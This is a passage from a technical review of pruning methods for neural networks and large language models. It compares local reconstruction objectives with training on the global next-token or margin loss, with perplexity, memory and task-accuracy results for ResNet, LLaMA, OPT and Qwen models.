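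The method works with weights chosen by any other method. Lucas and Mazumder removed three of every four weights from most layers of a ResNet50, using 3,000 training images and no retraining. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.4 points on ImageNet, compared with 7.6 and 29.42 points for the best earlier one-shot method. On MobileNet with 70% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 5.6 points, compared with 12.55 for the best competing method.

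Increasing $K$ in SNOWS changes only how the error is measured, not the data or the adjustable weights. The gain in accuracy with larger $K$ is therefore cleaner evidence against the purely local objective than Wagner's comparison of unit sizes, in which larger units also have more weights to adjust together. SNOWS may have kept improving where larger units did not because adjusting only one layer leaves less room for overfitting and the error sum still includes the near targets. However, the tests are on image networks, so the difference may have other causes.

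### What local objectives do well

A much simpler correction can also improve a pruned model. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to repair a faulty pruning method. While looking for the fault, the agent noticed that pruning weakened the outputs of a weight matrix very unevenly. Some rows lost more than 50% of their output's size, and others less than 10%.

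The agent then wrote a correction of about ten lines that restores the balance across rows and columns. With two pruning methods, it lowered perplexity by 18–50% on five models from three families, ranging from 125 million to 9 billion parameters. It added less than 1% to the computing time and achieved 92% of the improvement from a full least-squares fit. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that little room remains for more sophisticated methods, but their conclusion applies only to methods that fit each matrix separately. Wagner's results show that fitting half a block at once can do considerably better.

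Local methods also need little memory. In Shin and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-7B, layer-wise pruning needed 3.9 gigabytes of GPU memory, block-wise reconstruction 5.7 and cross-block reconstruction 10.6. Training the whole model takes more than 100 gigabytes. Wagner and colleagues reconstructed a model with 32 billion parameters on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, question the memory advantage of local methods. A local method has to store a layer's activations for all the calibration data, while ordinary training handles one small batch at a time and can keep inactive parts of the model off the GPU. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, storing the activations after one block in 16-bit precision would take about 34 gigabytes for 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, and about 550 gigabytes for the 32,768 passages of 2,048 tokens that Lee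 and colleagues use. The memory advantage therefore depends on keeping the calibration set small.

Local reconstruction can work well with a small set of passages. In Wagner's tests, LLaMA-3-8B reached a perplexity of 7.68 after 1.4 hours of reconstruction on 2,048 passages. MaskLoRA, which trains small additions to the weights on next-token prediction, reached 7.70 after 19 hours on 131,072 passages. On the smaller OPT-1.3B, reconstructing half a block at a time with 1,024 passages gave a perplexity of 15.60, while training all the remaining weights on the true loss with 131,072 passages gave 15.85.

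One plausible reason is that matching intermediate activations provides more training signal than predicting text. Each token supplies one correct answer for the next-token loss, but thousands of activations to match in every block.

### Optimizing the loss at high sparsity

Lee and colleagues criticize layer-wise objectives for removing most of a model's weights on three grounds. First, no practical method solves the layer-wise problem exactly, so errors remain and accumulate. Second, requiring every layer to match the original excludes sparse models that work differently, and it fixes the early layers before the later ones have changed. Third, even a perfect solution to the layer-wise problem may not minimize the loss.

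Their method, ELSA, minimizes the next-token loss directly while pushing the weights towards a sparse solution. It keeps two copies of the weights, a trained copy $x$ and a sparse copy $z$. At each round it trains $x$ to minimize

$$f(x)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|x-z+u\|^2$$

where $f$ is the loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards the sparse copy, and $u$ is a running total of the differences between the copies. It then makes a new $z$ by keeping only the most important entries of $x+u$, judged by their size and by an estimate of the loss's curvature. The growing total $u$ forces the two copies together.

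Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, also use the next-token loss but need much less memory. Their method, ETAPS, prunes in 32 stages and trains a small, scattered set of adjustments to the weights between stages. It scores each weight by its size times its average absolute gradient, and compares the scores across the whole model. With a target sparsity $S_{\max}$ and $P$ stages, the sparsity after stage $i$ is

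$$S_i=S_{\max}\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac{i}{P}\Big)^3\Big]$$

For a target of 90%, this removes 52% of the weights in the first eight stages and 79% by the sixteenth, so the last steps are smaller.

The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText, which is 5.47 for the unpruned model. ALPS is a layer-wise method that solves the local problem more accurately than SparseGPT. The ETAPS figures are from Randrianantenaina and colleagues, and the others are from Lee and colleagues.

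| Weights removed | SparseGPT | ALPS | ELSA | ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.01 | 6.86 | 7.50 | 6.66 |
| 70% | 27.12 | 19.39 | 13.20 | 10.99 |
| 80% | 107.3 | 48.43 | 20.83 | 14.17 |
| 90% | 1,430 | 248.8 | 26.97 | 20.98 |

At 50%, both local methods did better than ELSA, and ETAPS was only slightly ahead of them. At 70% and above, the methods that use the loss were far ahead. Even so, the most heavily pruned models were badly damaged. At 90%, ETAPS averaged 38.84% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with 32.20% for ALPS and 60.21% for the unpruned model.

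The table doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because ELSA and ETAPS used 32,768 passages and the local methods used 128. A partial control is to let Wanda choose which weights to remove, then train the rest on the loss with as much data as ELSA used. At 90% sparsity, this gave a perplexity of 42.40 in Lee's tests and 31.27 in those of Randrianantenaina and colleagues, who got 27.98 with their own run of ELSA. Wanda without further training gave perplexities in the thousands or higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the remaining weights on the loss, even though a local score had chosen them.

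Lee and colleagues tested the objective more directly by pruning OPT-125M to 90% sparsity with either reconstruction error or the next-token loss. They fixed the number of training steps and varied the number of passages from 256 to about 32,000. Reconstruction error gave lower perplexity when there was little data, but adding more soon stopped helping. With the next-token loss, perplexity kept falling as the data grew and eventually became the lower of the two. If overfitting were the only problem with reconstruction error, more data should have kept helping there too. The result suggests that the objective itself limits the model at high sparsity, although the evidence comes from one small model.

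This is compatible with Wagner's result for OPT-1.3B, where local reconstruction did better than training on a far larger sample. Wagner and colleagues removed only half of the weights, and a model can still come close to its original activations with the other half. It may not be able to with only a tenth of its weights, and fitting it to those activations could then use up capacity that it needs for prediction.

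Randrianantenaina and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. On LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, perplexity rose from 20.98 to 34.17 when they pruned in a single step, and to 32.64 when they scored weights by size alone. When they did not adjust the weights, it rose to 463, higher than the 232 that ALPS reached in the same tests. Using the loss to choose which weights to remove is therefore not enough to beat a good local method that adjusts the weights it keeps. At 50% sparsity, pruning in one step gave slightly lower perplexity than pruning gradually (6.54 versus 6.66).

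ETAPS took 1.66 GPU-hours for this model and ELSA took 3.24, while SparseGPT, a local method, took 0.06. Local methods are still the least compute-intensive option when moderate sparsity is enough.

### Accuracy on particular tasks

*From Local to Global* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) compares local and global objectives for removing whole attention heads and feed-forward channels. Its method, GISP, scores each component by its weights times the gradient of the loss. GISP removes a few components at a time and recomputes the scores after each step.

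These small steps matter when a large share of the model is removed. On Llama-2-7B, making all the removals in one step gave a lower perplexity than Wanda-sp, a version of Wanda for whole components, at 20% removal (17.93 compared with 22.71), but a much higher one at 50% (159.47 compared with 81.47). With 112 steps, GISP reached 64.07 at 50%. A global objective doesn't solve the problem of components that can replace each other, because one-step scores are still calculated as if all the other components will stay.

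Wang and colleagues mainly claim that local methods can't make good use of examples from a task. They pruned Llama-2-13B by 40% using either general web text or training examples from seven commonsense tasks, then measured average accuracy on those tasks, which is 69.19% for the unpruned model. FLAP, like OWL, is a local method that removes different amounts from different layers.

| Method | General text | Task examples |
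|---|---|---|
| Wanda-sp | 58.24% | 59.11% |
| OWL | 59.87% | 60.84% |
| FLAP | 61.73% | 59.89% |
| GISP with next-token loss | 55.49% | 61.74% |
| GISP with margin loss | not applicable | 63.34% |

The margin loss measures how much a component affects the gap between the losses of the right and wrong answers. Preserving this gap matters because the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss.

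Task examples helped GISP much more than they helped the local methods, but with general text GISP was the least accurate method in the table. Its advantage on these tasks came entirely from the task examples and the margin loss, so the next-token loss on general text can also be the wrong objective.

Task examples did help one local method, Wanda-sp, on school mathematics problems. After Wang and colleagues removed 20% of Qwen3-8B with Wanda-sp, the model solved 25.40% of the GSM8K problems when they calibrated on general text and 85.90% when they used examples from GSM8K. With GISP, the score rose from 47.31% to 90.52%. The unpruned model solved 96.74%. Local error does not measure whether an answer is right, but the calibration text determines which activations are used to compute it, as when ModHiFi used Alpaca instead of WikiText. When they removed 30%, task examples helped Wanda-sp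 much less, and the model solved only 16.38% of the problems with them, compared with 79.68% for GISP.
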